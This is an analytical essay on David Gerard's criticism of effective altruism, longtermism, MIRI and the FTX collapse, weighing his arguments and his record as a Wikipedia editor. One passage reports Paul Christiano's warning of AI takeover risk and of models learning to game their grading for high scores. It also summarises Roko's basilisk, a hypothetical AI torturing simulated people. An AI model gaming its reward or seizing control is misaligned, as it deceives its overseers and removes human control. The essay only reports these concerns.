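# David Gerard on effective altruism, longtermism and the collapse of FTX

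## Who is David Gerard, and what had he said about effective altruism before FTX collapsed?

David Gerard is an Australian writer and IT systems administrator who became known as a critic of cryptocurrency. He is also one of the longest-standing critics of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or work does the most good. He had been writing against the movement for eight years when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was an effective altruist and a large donor to the movement.

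His first book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain* (2017), criticises bitcoin for the energy it uses and for how often thieves empty the exchanges that hold it. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) is about Facebook's attempt to launch its own currency. He also runs a crypto news site with the same name as his first book, and he wrote about FTX there. A later site, Pivot to AI, covers the AI industry in the same scornful tone.

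Gerard has been a volunteer wiki editor for much longer than he has been a journalist. In *Reliable Sources*, a long and hostile study of Gerard from 2024, the pseudonymous essayist tracingwoodgrains credits him with more than 200,000 edits to Wikipedia, where he became an administrator in 2004 and served on and off as a spokesman in Britain. He made about 30,000 more on RationalWiki, a site that rebuts and mocks pseudoscience, and he also maintains its servers. Most of what he said about effective altruism before 2022 was on these two sites, so his views are harder to establish than if he had written signed articles.

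### The people and organisations he writes about

Effective altruism grew out of several charity-research groups inspired by the philosopher Peter Singer's work. Gerard (2023), in *Ineffective altruism*, calls it a subculture that wants to quantify charity, and he does not object to that aim. Its members might compare the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets to the cost of saving one by some other means, then fund the cheaper option. Some take highly paid jobs in order to donate much of their income, a practice called earning to give.

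Part of the movement later adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists care a great deal about existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and many of them consider advanced AI the greatest such risk.

That worry came largely from the rationalists, the community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the website LessWrong. Yudkowsky also founded an AI risk organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which appears in older texts as the Singularity Institute. Rationalists and effective altruists are separate groups that share many members, and Gerard often treats them together.

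Bankman-Fried owned FTX and a trading firm, Alameda Research, which used FTX customers' money. FTX had a longtermist grant programme, the FTX Future Fund, whose staff resigned in November 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna are the main funders of the largest grantmaker aligned with the movement, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

### From LessWrong regular to opponent

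Gerard took part in the rationalist community before he became a critic of it. He began posting on LessWrong in October 2010 and, according to tracingwoodgrains, left more than three thousand comments over the next few years, most of them friendly. He said he had expected the site to be far weirder. He liked how many very clever people were there, and he found that users rewarded criticism if he phrased it well. He also started RationalWiki's article on LessWrong, which praised Yudkowsky's writing as thought-provoking but listed the "personality cult" around him as a fault.

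His complaints about LessWrong built up slowly. He thought the site had libertarian politics that its users refused to examine. Conversations about race and IQ repelled him, and when someone raised the subject at a meetup, he decided not to attend another. A LessWrong user also posted a thought experiment called Roko's basilisk, which Yudkowsky deleted. In Gerard's summary, a good future AI would be morally bound to torture a simulation of anyone who had not given enough money to create it. Most users saw this as a passing oddity, but Gerard thought it was a defining moment in the site's history, and he says he wrote most of RationalWiki's article about it. By early 2014 he was telling LessWrong's users that he found much of the site "utterly offputting and repellent".

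His hostility to crypto dates from the same years. In June 2011 he published a scathing piece on bitcoin and started a RationalWiki article mocking it. One bitcoin then cost about $6, and tracingwoodgrains points out that by 2024 the price was $50,000. The mockery was terrible investment advice, but his books mainly make other complaints. One is that exchanges are unreliable, which the collapse of FTX supported.

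Gerard's two interests are also connected through Elizabeth Sandifer, an old friend from Wikipedia. He says she was responsible for him starting his first crypto book. He had earlier spent months helping her with *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book of essays whose title piece deals with Yudkowsky and with writers of the online far right. He was therefore already familiar with both subjects when he wrote about FTX.

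### The 2014 charges

In April 2014, around the time he was giving up on LessWrong, Gerard created RationalWiki's article on effective altruism. As tracingwoodgrains quotes it, the article described the movement as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other on what wonderful human beings they are". It said they took rapacious jobs and chose their charities well but never questioned the system that had produced the problems. It also called the movement a vehicle for the libertarian idea that charity is better than government action, and said members often excused downright evil work by pointing to how much they gave away.

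The first of two serious charges here is that earning to give gives people an excuse for doing harm. If donations can outweigh the damage a job does, a large enough salary will justify almost any job. The usual defence is that somebody would hold the job anyway, so it may as well be somebody who gives the money to malaria charities. I think that is a decent answer for a junior trader at a bank.

It is a poor one for someone who founds the firm, since without the founder there would be no job to fill.

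The other charge is that effective altruists treat poverty as a matter for donors and do not address its political causes. Effective altruists do emphasise donations, but the label "libertarian" is less well supported. Some of the evidence against it comes from RationalWiki, whose article *Effective altruism*, as it stood in March 2021, repeats a complaint that Open Philanthropy had dropped its analytical rigour to back politically liberal charities. A movement whose biggest grantmaker draws that complaint is unlikely to be a vehicle for arguing that government should do less.

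By 2021 many people had worked on that article, and its tone had changed considerably. The lines about rapacious and evil jobs were gone. The article now explained fairly patiently how charity evaluators work, and noted that people who earn to give do not always take the best-paid job, because they also care about things like stress and how a company treats its staff. It still sharply criticized money going to MIRI. It opened with the Brazilian archbishop Hélder Câmara's remark that people called him a saint for feeding the poor and a communist for asking why they were poor, which is a gentler form of the 2014 complaint about politics. But the text does not show who wrote which sentence, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to Gerard.

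The 2021 article warns that effective altruists invented neither charity nor the evaluation of charities, though some behave as if they had. Gerard makes nearly the same remark under his own name in 2023. He is also kinder in 2023 than he was in 2014. He writes that the movement contains many good people who are working hard to improve the world, and he aims most of his anger at its leaders and at the AI wing.

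### The case against Gerard as a source

Two effective altruists tried to improve the RationalWiki article a few months after it appeared. Gerard reverted one's edits, and another user reverted the other's. Such reverts were ordinary on RationalWiki, which exists partly to mock. Wikipedia asks its editors to be neutral, and the main charge in *Reliable Sources* is that Gerard brought the same quarrels there.

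Wikipedia's articles are supposed to be based on reliable sources, and its editors decide by discussion which outlets are reliable. An editor who gets an outlet ruled unreliable can then delete citations to it in bulk without arguing each case. Gerard did a lot of this work, and tracingwoodgrains argues that his standards varied with his sympathies. He defended the *Huffington Post* on Wikipedia as a perfectly normal news organisation, but wrote of it on RationalWiki that "the truth is not in them".

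The most damaging example concerns neoreaction, an anti-democratic far-right movement that formed around the blogger Curtis Yarvin. Gerard wanted LessWrong's Wikipedia article to link the site to the movement. He had helped research and edit Sandifer's book, which cites the RationalWiki article on the basilisk. Adam Riggio, who knew both Gerard and Sandifer, wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard then cited the essay on Wikipedia as a reliable source for the link. Gerard had once added a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong's members called themselves neoreactionaries, but he removed it when he later gave neoreaction its own section.

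This looks bad, though the sourcing was not quite as circular as the essay makes it seem. The Wikipedia article also cited TechCrunch and a German newspaper, the *FAZ*. TechCrunch had noted in passing that neoreactionaries turned up on LessWrong. The essay's author guesses that the *FAZ* took its claim from something Gerard had written.

Gerard brought up effective altruism itself on the noticeboard where Wikipedia's editors deal with fringe theories. He wanted help keeping a member of the movement, who was then caught up in a minor scandal, on a list of its most prominent figures. He said effective altruism belonged on the noticeboard because it kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as a very valuable form of charity. Taken literally, that is false. The AI charities that some effective altruists support are worried about a rogue AI that treats people as raw material,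 as Gerard himself wrote in a 2023 essay, and the basilisk is a different idea. When other editors raised his record of mocking the movement, he answered that advocating a fringe movement and declining to advocate one were not symmetrical. This has some merit, since Wikipedia does have trouble with people who promote their own causes. But it assumes that effective altruism is a fringe movement, which is what he had been asked to show.

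Wikipedia has restricted him more than once:

- In 2009 its Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that settles disputes, took away two of his tools. One showed him the IP addresses behind accounts and the other let him remove data permanently. The Register (2009) reported the committee's view that he had published what looked like private data obtained with the first. Gerard called this libel, and the committee then suppressed its own statement, to the annoyance of many editors, as Hiding, Dank and Pretzels (2009), in *Discussion Report And Miscellaneous Articulations*, recorded at the time.
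- In 2013 the committee admonished him for locking the article on Chelsea Manning during a fight over her name, and barred him from using administrator tools on pages about transgender issues.
- After February 2021 Wikipedia's editors voted to ban him from the subject of Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky. Gerard had sent a *New York Times* reporter a large amount of material for a critical article about Alexander, and had been the most active editor of Alexander's Wikipedia page while the row over that article went on.
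- In July 2025 he resigned as an administrator after editors opened a recall petition. Under the rules on Wikipedia's administrator recall page, such a petition can force an administrator to ask the community for the role again. He left before it came to that.

Only the 2021 ban is directly relevant here. It is also the hardest to explain away, because the editors who voted for it were judging this exact conflict of interest.

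*Reliable Sources* is not neutral either, and says so at the outset. Its author describes himself as a close onlooker with "strong opinions about the matter" and has rationalist and effective altruist friends. He began writing after Gerard boasted of having briefed the *Guardian* for a harsh article about a conference the author had attended. He asked Gerard for comment, but Gerard declined, saying that he could not see it as a productive use of his time and that the public records were there to work from.

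Readers raised two objections. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the essay understated the link between LessWrong and neoreaction, and pointed to an afterparty that Yarvin had recently held around Manifest, a conference popular with rationalists. If that is right, Gerard's sourcing was poor but his claim had some truth in it, at least by 2024. Other readers, including some who had found Gerard maddening to deal with, accepted the record of his edits but distrusted the essay's explanation that he was taking revenge on LessWrong because the internet had disappointed him. The author replied that he had marked his opinions as opinions, but readers can't check Gerard's motives the way they can check his edits.

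Gerard has been a party to this quarrel since about 2014, and all of this is good evidence that he is not a detached reporter on effective altruism or the rationalists. It is much weaker evidence about whether any particular claim he makes is true. For instance, whether the movement's leaders ignored warnings about Bankman-Fried depends on what they heard and did, not on edits to a Wikipedia page.

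Gerard says he supplied material to the *New York Times* for its article on Alexander and to the *Guardian* for its piece on the conference. When he and a newspaper make the same accusation, it is therefore worth checking whether the newspaper got it from him before treating them as independent sources.

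## Why does Gerard think the turn to longtermism and AI risk was a mistake?

Gerard made his case in a social media thread soon after FTX collapsed, and he repeated much of it in his February 2023 essay. In the thread, he responds to effective altruism one claim at a time. One claim is that some charities do more good than others, so people should give to the better ones, which he calls obvious and sensible. He also agrees that people in rich countries are rich by the world's standards, even when they don't feel it, and almost certainly ought to give more than they do.

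Gerard's objections begin with the next claim, that donors can and should "stack-rank" every charitable project in the world by an objective numerical score. His entire comment on it is "wait what". The ranking then puts the fight against unfriendly AI at the top, and he writes "WHAT ARE THE ODDS" because the people who drew it up have a charity for that purpose.

Gerard thinks most effective altruists are "desperately sincere" rather than running a racket, and that they probably make more good things happen than would happen otherwise. He describes the movement as "three or four movements in a trenchcoat", some of which do good work while others are "rationalist AI cultists". He wants the rest to get rid of the AI faction, which he equates with the longtermists, but admits this would be hard because that faction does so much of the organising.

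### Ranking every cause on one scale

Gerard mocks the single scale without saying what is wrong with it. An evaluator can compare two malaria programmes by deaths prevented per dollar because researchers have run trials that count deaths. But putting AI research on the same scale requires estimating the chance that it will prevent a catastrophe, with no trials to draw on. That estimate then largely determines the ranking.

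Still, donors can't avoid comparing causes. Anyone who gives to malaria nets has passed over AI research, whether or not they scored the two. In *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert interview the philosopher for their bioethics podcast. Thorstad is one of the most careful critics of longtermism, but he defends effective altruists here. He points out that an evaluator that declines to rank causes can only judge things like overheads and financial transparency, which are not what a donor most needs to know.

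Effective altruists also rank charities less uniformly than Gerard implies. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, did not compare MIRI directly with the Against Malaria Foundation. A commenter under *Why GiveWell can’t recommend MIRI or anything like it* thought the reasons were partly strategic, because the comparison would weaken GiveWell's brand among its donors. Some individuals do compare charities across causes. Dickens, an effective altruist who published his reasoning about where to donate, found that MIRI made "the strongest case for an extraordinarily high impact". His other finalists were an animal charity evaluator and a group that raised money for both.

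The conflict of interest was real in at least one early case. In 2003 a user called Anand argued, on the wiki of a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran, that a donation to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute would do more good than one to prevent the spread of HIV. But the coincidence that Gerard finds funny can have an innocent explanation. People who believe AI is the greatest danger tend to start an AI charity and then recommend it, much as malaria specialists recommend malaria charities. Their stake in the answer is a good reason to check their estimates, but it does not show that the estimates are wrong.

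### Did the AI faction found the movement or take it over?

Gerard gives two accounts of the movement's history. In the thread, he says the AI faction named effective altruism and "gathered the others into the trenchcoat". In the essay, he says the rationalists "more or less" took the movement over and Yudkowsky came up with its name. A group can hardly take over a movement it assembled, so the two accounts need to be checked separately.

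Gerard is partly right about the name. Anand's 2003 page used the phrase "effectively altruistic", and Yudkowsky wrote "effective altruist" in a 2007 blog post, as RationalWiki's article *Effective altruism* records. But the movement's name came from a vote in December 2011 to name a legal umbrella for two Oxford groups, Giving What We Can and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which needed one to employ staff. *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (MacAskill, 2014) lists seventeen people who voted, and Yudkowsky was not one of them. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin over options that included Rational Altruist Community, Evidence-based Charity Association and Big Visions Network. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start both groups, had pushed for "Effective Altruism" but did not expect it to catch on, and the Centre was not supposed to have a public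 presence.

Some of the voters had read LessWrong, so one of them may have picked up the phrase there and forgotten. Yudkowsky commented under MacAskill's post that he was proud to have used it once in 2007, but that calling him its inventor might give him too much credit.

In *A Name for a Movement?*, Kaufman (2012) listed eight names then in use for the movement and six groups and websites that belonged to it. The six include GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, but no AI organisation.

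The Oxford founders did not care only about poverty, so that does not settle the matter against Gerard. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, Gleiberman (2023) followed the movement's public forums for four years, analysed 4,836 texts, and found existential risk there from the beginning. Toby Ord thought of Giving What We Can in 2007, while he was a researcher at the institute of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who popularised the idea of existential risk. Bostrom helped create the group's first logo. Nick Beckstead, who also voted on the name, was writing a thesis about the far future while he talked to the press about poverty. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that new members tended to start with poverty or animal suffering, and that arguments for reducing existential risk often won them over later. Gleiberman concludes that the movement always had a public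 face concerned with poverty and a core concerned with AI and existential risk.

Gleiberman's evidence weakens the takeover story, because if the founders already worried about existential risk, nobody had to seize the movement from them. It only partly supports the other version, because these founders were Oxford philosophers with ties to Bostrom, whereas Gerard means Yudkowsky's circle, a different group that overlapped with theirs. Her thesis also does not fit GiveWell well, since GiveWell was as old as Giving What We Can and turned MIRI down in 2012. She worked from public texts without interviewing members, so she can show what the founders believed more easily than what they meant the poverty work to achieve.

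The longtermists also did not end up with the whole movement. In a 2014 survey that RationalWiki cites, 211 people said they had given to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, though the respondents were self-selected. Ten years later, Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* found that AI risk had caught up with global health, and the two were tied as the top causes. On average, members wanted about 35% of resources to go to longtermist causes, 37% to causes that help people in the near term and 24% to animals.

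The most committed members lean further towards longtermism. In the previous survey, Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey*, 47% of highly engaged members gave top priority only to a longtermist cause, and 13% only to a near-term one. "More or less taken over" is a fair description of the inner circle, but not of the membership as a whole.

### The 10^54 future people

Gerard's harshest line is that longtermists "literally care more" about 10^54 hypothetical human emulations (human minds run as software) than about people who exist now. The figure comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he estimated that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers could produce at least 10^54 years of subjective life.

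Bostrom was counting life-years, which Gerard mistakenly reported as people. At a hundred years per life, Bostrom's figure comes to 10^52 lives. The mistake doesn't affect Gerard's argument, and Bostrom soon gave a higher estimate. Newberry reports in *How many lives does the future hold* that Bostrom's 2014 book gives at least 10^35 human lives, or 10^58 if digital people count.

Bostrom concluded from the 2013 figure that, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth vastly more than a billion lives. The journalist Dylan Matthews quoted this in a 2015 Vox article, which Gerard links, and said it was what enthusiasts meant when they called ending world poverty a "rounding error". Other effective altruists disliked the phrase. *Effective altruism is a big tent* argues in response that cutting poverty also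 helps in the long term, because it makes people better educated and more productive.

The argument does not need emulations or space travel, and a more modest version from the same paper shows better how it works. Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. That comes to 10^16 future lives. Now suppose some project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8:

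10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

The project saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Hardly anything else a donor could fund would come close.

The argument depends on four assumptions. The first is that future people count as much as living ones. Gerard says longtermists weight them "much more heavily", but the usual argument weights everybody equally and gives priority to the future because far more people could live then. The second is that making it possible for someone to exist is comparable to saving someone who already does. The third is that the probability of 10^-8 is roughly right, though nobody can measure it. The fourth is that a one in a hundred million chance of saving 10^16 lives is as good as saving 10^8 for certain, which many people would deny.

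Hilary Greaves and MacAskill gave the standard defence in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). As Pierson and Gibert summarise it, humanity would have over 200,000 years left even if it lasted only as long as a typical mammal species, and people today can affect that future by reducing existential risks. Reducing those risks by a millionth of a percentage point would then do more expected good than malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider the objection that this means chasing tiny probabilities, and think their argument still holds.

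Matthews complained that such calculations give "a false sense of statistical precision". Alexander (2015) replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that critics who keep lowering the probability until the argument fails are making an extreme claim themselves, usually without noticing.

Thorstad's objections are more damaging because he accepts the method and disputes the inputs. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists ignore background risk. Saving humanity this century is worth 10^16 lives only if humanity then survives the ten million centuries that follow. If each of those centuries carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would last about a hundred more centuries on average, or 10^11 lives at a billion lives a century. The same project would then save a thousand people instead of a hundred million.

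He also thinks longtermists confuse the risk in one century with the total risk over all time. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting the full billion years, the risk per century has to average less than about two in a million. A project that makes this century slightly safer doesn't bring the average down to that level.

His remaining complaint is that longtermists often assume people will quickly fill whatever room there is. A forum *Summary* of the paper gives an example from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model of space settlement. If each planet takes 1,000 years to colonise, then in the model, work on existential risk is preferable only when the chance of extinction stays below about 0.145% a century. That limit is almost ten times stricter than under faster settlement.

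Longtermists reply that humanity may be passing through an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk could fall almost to zero. If that has even a 1% chance of being true in the example above, the expected future returns to 10^14 lives and the project saves a million. A commenter under *Extinction risk and longtermism* complains that academic critics such as Thorstad give too little weight to this kind of uncertainty about which model is right. Thorstad answers that there is little evidence for such a fall in risk.

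There is a real dispute over how much weight to give an untestable guess about the remote future. Gerard's suspicion of 10^54 is reasonable, but he doesn't address these questions. He blames the preoccupation with emulations on the AI faction, not the whole movement. The 2024 survey is consistent with that, since members as a whole were mildly sceptical that most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. The survey also gives some support to his complaint that longtermists care too little about climate change. Pedersen and Moss found that 38% of all respondents would give climate change no resources or only some, and that people who agreed with longtermist ideas tended to rate it lower.

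### Is the Make-A-Wish Foundation more effective than MIRI?

The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children. Gerard writes that it is "literally a more effective charity than MIRI", and in the thread he recommends the line as a way to infuriate effective altruists, because they like to cite Make-A-Wish as a charity whose money could do more good elsewhere. *Efficient Charity*, a post on LessWrong, makes such a comparison.

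Gerard gives no calculation. His comparison of a sick child's wish with mathematics papers also requires the single scale he objected to.

His claim would be true if MIRI's research did no good, because a granted wish is worth something. It would also be true if MIRI did harm, perhaps by drawing clever people into building AI. Gerard seems to believe the research does no good, since he says MIRI collects mathematicians and sets them to work "doing very little indeed".

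If MIRI has some chance of helping, even a very small one could make it a better use of money than Make-A-Wish. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a wish costs $10,000 and is worth a thousandth of a life. Make-A-Wish then does as much good as saving one life for every $10 million it spends. With about eight billion people alive, MIRI would do better if $10 million cut the risk of extinction by more than one part in eight billion. That reduction seems tiny, but nobody can estimate an effect so small, and a useless organisation wouldn't achieve even that.

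GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky reviewed MIRI in 2012. RationalWiki's *Effective altruism* reports that GiveWell thought donating to MIRI was worse for MIRI's own cause than not donating. Karnofsky is more cautious in the passage it quotes. He did not think he had made a tight case that MIRI's work had low or negative value, because MIRI's own arguments were "too vague for such a rebuttal to be possible". This verdict is embarrassing for MIRI, but it does not justify Gerard's "literally". Karnofsky later ran Open Philanthropy, which had made AI safety a priority by 2016, as Gleiberman notes. He had evidently come to take the danger seriously, whatever he thought of MIRI.

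### The danger to people alive now

The Make-A-Wish calculation left out future generations, and many people who worry about AI would leave them out too. Someone can think AI risk is important without caring about the distant future. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a few decades, the expected death toll is 800 million people alive today, and cutting that chance by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation.

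A commenter under *Allow me to generalize* on LessWrong wrote that MIRI's donors generally put the chance of disaster at perhaps 10%, or even 99%, and do not multiply a one in a million chance by an enormous number of lives. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* adds that MIRI had rejected the tiny-probability argument years before 2015. Philosophers call that argument Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that anyone who strictly follows the expected-value calculation has to pay, however unlikely the promise is. Yudkowsky himself came up with the problem and presented it as unsolved.

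In practice, longtermism and concern about AI risk still go together. When readers of the 2024 survey asked why AI risk counted as a longtermist cause if it might strike within ten years, the reply was that members who rate it highly also want to give almost twice as much to longtermist causes. Thorstad says that effective altruists focused more on AI in 2024 and 2025, so much so that some may argue people can worry about it without longtermism. Gerard was therefore attacking the longtermist argument, which was the most prominent when he wrote. If that argument is set aside, his case rests on the claim that the danger is imaginary.

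Gerard gave little argument that the turn was a mistake. In February 2023 he wrote that Yudkowsky and his followers believe the apocalypse is "imminent", italicising the word without elaborating. That belief was easier to laugh at then. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% that February.

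*'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026) reported on a lecture that November by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that models are learning to game their grading because training rewards them for high scores and not for actually helping people. Gerard might discount Christiano because he has for many years belonged to circles that Gerard distrusts. Geoffrey Hinton is harder to discount on those grounds because his reputation comes from his work on neural networks. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

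None of this proves that a takeover is coming, and there is a serious sceptical case. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and they want governments and institutions to put more into making society resilient. But they also expect rapid progress to continue, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. Gerard makes no comparable argument in his 2023 essay, where he only calls Yudkowsky an "Artificial Intelligence crank".

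## What does Gerard think the FTX collapse shows about effective altruism?

FTX was the kind of company Gerard knew best. He thinks Bankman-Fried conned the effective altruists along with his customers, and that the movement's leaders had reason not to trust him. He also suspects that their moral reasoning gave Bankman-Fried a good excuse for stealing. These claims do not fit together perfectly, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

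### How FTX failed

Customers deposited money and cryptocurrency with FTX to trade, and they expected to get it back on request. Bankman-Fried let Alameda use it instead. Castor and Gerard (2022), in *FTX*, went through the charges that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had just filed against Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer. (Amy Castor is a crypto journalist who wrote many of these reports with Gerard.) Wang had built a back door that let Alameda take customers' funds, and Alameda had been taking them since FTX started. It took them faster in 2022, particularly after the cryptocurrency Terra-Luna crashed that May.

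Alameda's collateral was largely FTT, a token FTX had created. FTX spent part of its profits buying the tokens back, so *Sadly, FTX*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likens them to junior shares without votes. According to the Commission, Bankman-Fried's circle also bought FTT on the open market to push up the price, which let Alameda borrow more against the tokens it held. Molly White notes in *Annotated*, a commentary on Bankman-Fried's own account of the collapse, that the customer money lent to Alameda exceeded everything FTX had ever earned.

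In November 2022 somebody leaked Alameda's balance sheet, which showed large holdings of FTT. Ellison said the document was incomplete and Alameda was fine. Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that he would sell more than $500 million of FTT. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. Binance agreed to buy FTX but backed out a day later, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

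A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison in March 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026). The trial judge refused him a new trial in April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports. On 12 June the federal appeals court in New York upheld the conviction, the sentence and an $11.02 billion forfeiture. The court wrote that he had used FTX "as his own personal piggy bank", WSB-TV reported. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government's response was due on 16 November.

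Bankman-Fried's main defence is that FTX was solvent all along and merely ran short of cash. Some of its investments, above all a stake in the AI company Anthropic, did rise greatly in value after the bankruptcy and have helped repay customers. White explains in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal* that this did not help him in court because a person who lies to get other people's money commits fraud, whether or not he means them to lose it and whether or not his investments pay off.

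FTX (2026) announced a fifth payment to creditors, of about $900 million, for 31 July. That brought customers with approved claims to 105% of what FTX owed them, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). But the bankruptcy court values those claims in dollars at the prices of 11 November 2022, when the market was very low. A customer who had one bitcoin on FTX gets back its value that day plus a little extra, and misses the later rise in price. Some claims are still in dispute.

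### What his crypto reporting added

In his first report on the collapse, on 8 November, Gerard compared FTX to Bear Stearns, the bank that failed six months before Lehman Brothers in 2008. Four days later he introduced his *Foreign Policy* article on Bankman-Fried with the line "All crypto companies are as Quadriga as they can get away with." Quadriga was a Canadian exchange whose founder died in 2018. Investigators later found that the founder had gambled away customers' deposits.

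So to Gerard FTX was a normal crypto company that had been caught. In their December report, he and Castor list the tricks such companies use to look solvent:

- They invent a token and enter it in the accounts at a price they could never sell it for.
- They lend to one another, and each company counts the loans as assets.
- They buy other companies and use their assets to fill the holes in their own books.
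- They move money into an account for the morning on which an accountant will check it, then move it out again for someone else's check.

FTT is a clear case of the first. The list explains most of how FTX worked without mentioning effective altruism. Commentators who knew the movement but not the crypto industry tended to look for the cause in Bankman-Fried's philosophy. Gerard had seen the same thing happen at companies whose founders had no particular philosophy. By the time of the trial, he placed Bankman-Fried among founders who pose as Steve Jobs but "keep turning out to be Elizabeth Holmes", the convicted head of the blood-testing company Theranos.

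"All of them" is too sweeping, though. A depositor or a charity can't use an accusation against every company in an industry to work out which one will fail.

### Were effective altruists the victims of an affinity fraud?

In his February 2023 essay, Gerard says the most useful way to look at FTX and effective altruism is as an affinity fraud, in which a con man tells members of a group "trust me, I'm one of you" and then robs them. He writes that the movement's hard-working members "were cheated as badly by Sam Bankman-Fried as any FTX creditor was".

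There is good evidence that Bankman-Fried had the movement's trust and used it. Gerard says that Bankman-Fried and Ellison worked hard to promote crypto, and FTX in particular, to effective altruists. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used a testimonial from Bankman-Fried to advertise earning to give. His wealth also became central to the movement's plans. Gerard quotes a member who noted in 2021 that the movement's "portfolio" was "highly tilted towards Facebook and FTX" (Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that effective altruists worldwide had "largely reoriented" themselves around Bankman-Fried's promise to give nearly everything away. Bankman-Fried's fortune went from about $15 billion to less than nothing in two or three days.

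FTX differs from a normal affinity fraud, in which the members hand over their savings, because effective altruist organisations mostly received grants from Bankman-Fried. Bernie Madoff, whose huge Ponzi scheme collapsed in 2008, ruined Jewish charities that had invested with him. The effective altruist organisations were more like the charities Madoff had donated to, which Castor and Gerard discuss because many of them had to give the money back.

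Programmes lost their funding overnight, and Effective Ventures, the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, returned about $27 million to the bankrupt estate. But it is an exaggeration to say the movement suffered "as badly as any FTX creditor", because losing an expected grant is not the same as losing savings. The comparison is true only of members who took the advice and put their own money into FTX.

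Gerard's description fits Alameda's early days better. Effective altruists were among its first employees and lenders in 2017 and 2018, and they lent to Bankman-Fried, a young man with little record, because he was one of them. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, was one of the lenders, though he later got his money out. By 2022 most of the people with money on FTX had never heard of effective altruism. Many had come through advertising, including a Super Bowl commercial with the comedian Larry David. The movement's trust helped Bankman-Fried get started and made him look respectable, but it can't explain how he took billions of dollars from strangers.

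Bankman-Fried was also a genuine effective altruist. McBain (2023) begins *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion* with the moral philosopher MacAskill advising him to consider banking, years before FTX existed. Bankman-Fried was then a gifted maths student who wanted to do as much good as he could. Ellison was an effective altruist as well, as White notes in her guide to the trial's witnesses. In his thread after the collapse, Gerard called the FTX and Alameda crew "hardcore" members of the movement's AI wing.

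This is less of a problem for Gerard than it first appears, since people who commit affinity fraud often do belong to the group, as Madoff did. The important question is whether Bankman-Fried used his membership to lure victims, and the evidence is mixed. Days after the bankruptcy, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in an exchange of messages whether the ethics had been mostly a front. He answered "yeah", then added that this was not all of it. He was disgraced by then and writing to a reporter late at night, so neither half of his answer is strong evidence.

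### Did his philosophy lead him to it?

The main alternative to Gerard's account is that Bankman-Fried meant what he said about doing good, and that this was the problem. *What Sam Bankman-Fried’s downfall means for effective altruism* (2022) opens with an interview from early 2022, in which the economist Tyler Cowen offered him a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of doubling the number of worlds and a 49% chance of destroying them all. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep taking the bet. Each round is favourable on average, so someone who is "risk neutral" about the good he does should always accept, although the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about one in 840.

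At the trial Ellison testified that he talked in much the same way in private. He would accept a coin flip that might destroy the world, she said, if winning made the world more than twice as good. She also said he called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit with that. Her evidence needs some caution, because she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, but it is the best support there is for the view that ideas played a part. Dylan Matthews had already blamed "profound philosophical errors" in Vox's *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen* (2022). (Vox was itself returning $200,000 of Bankman-Fried's money at the time.)

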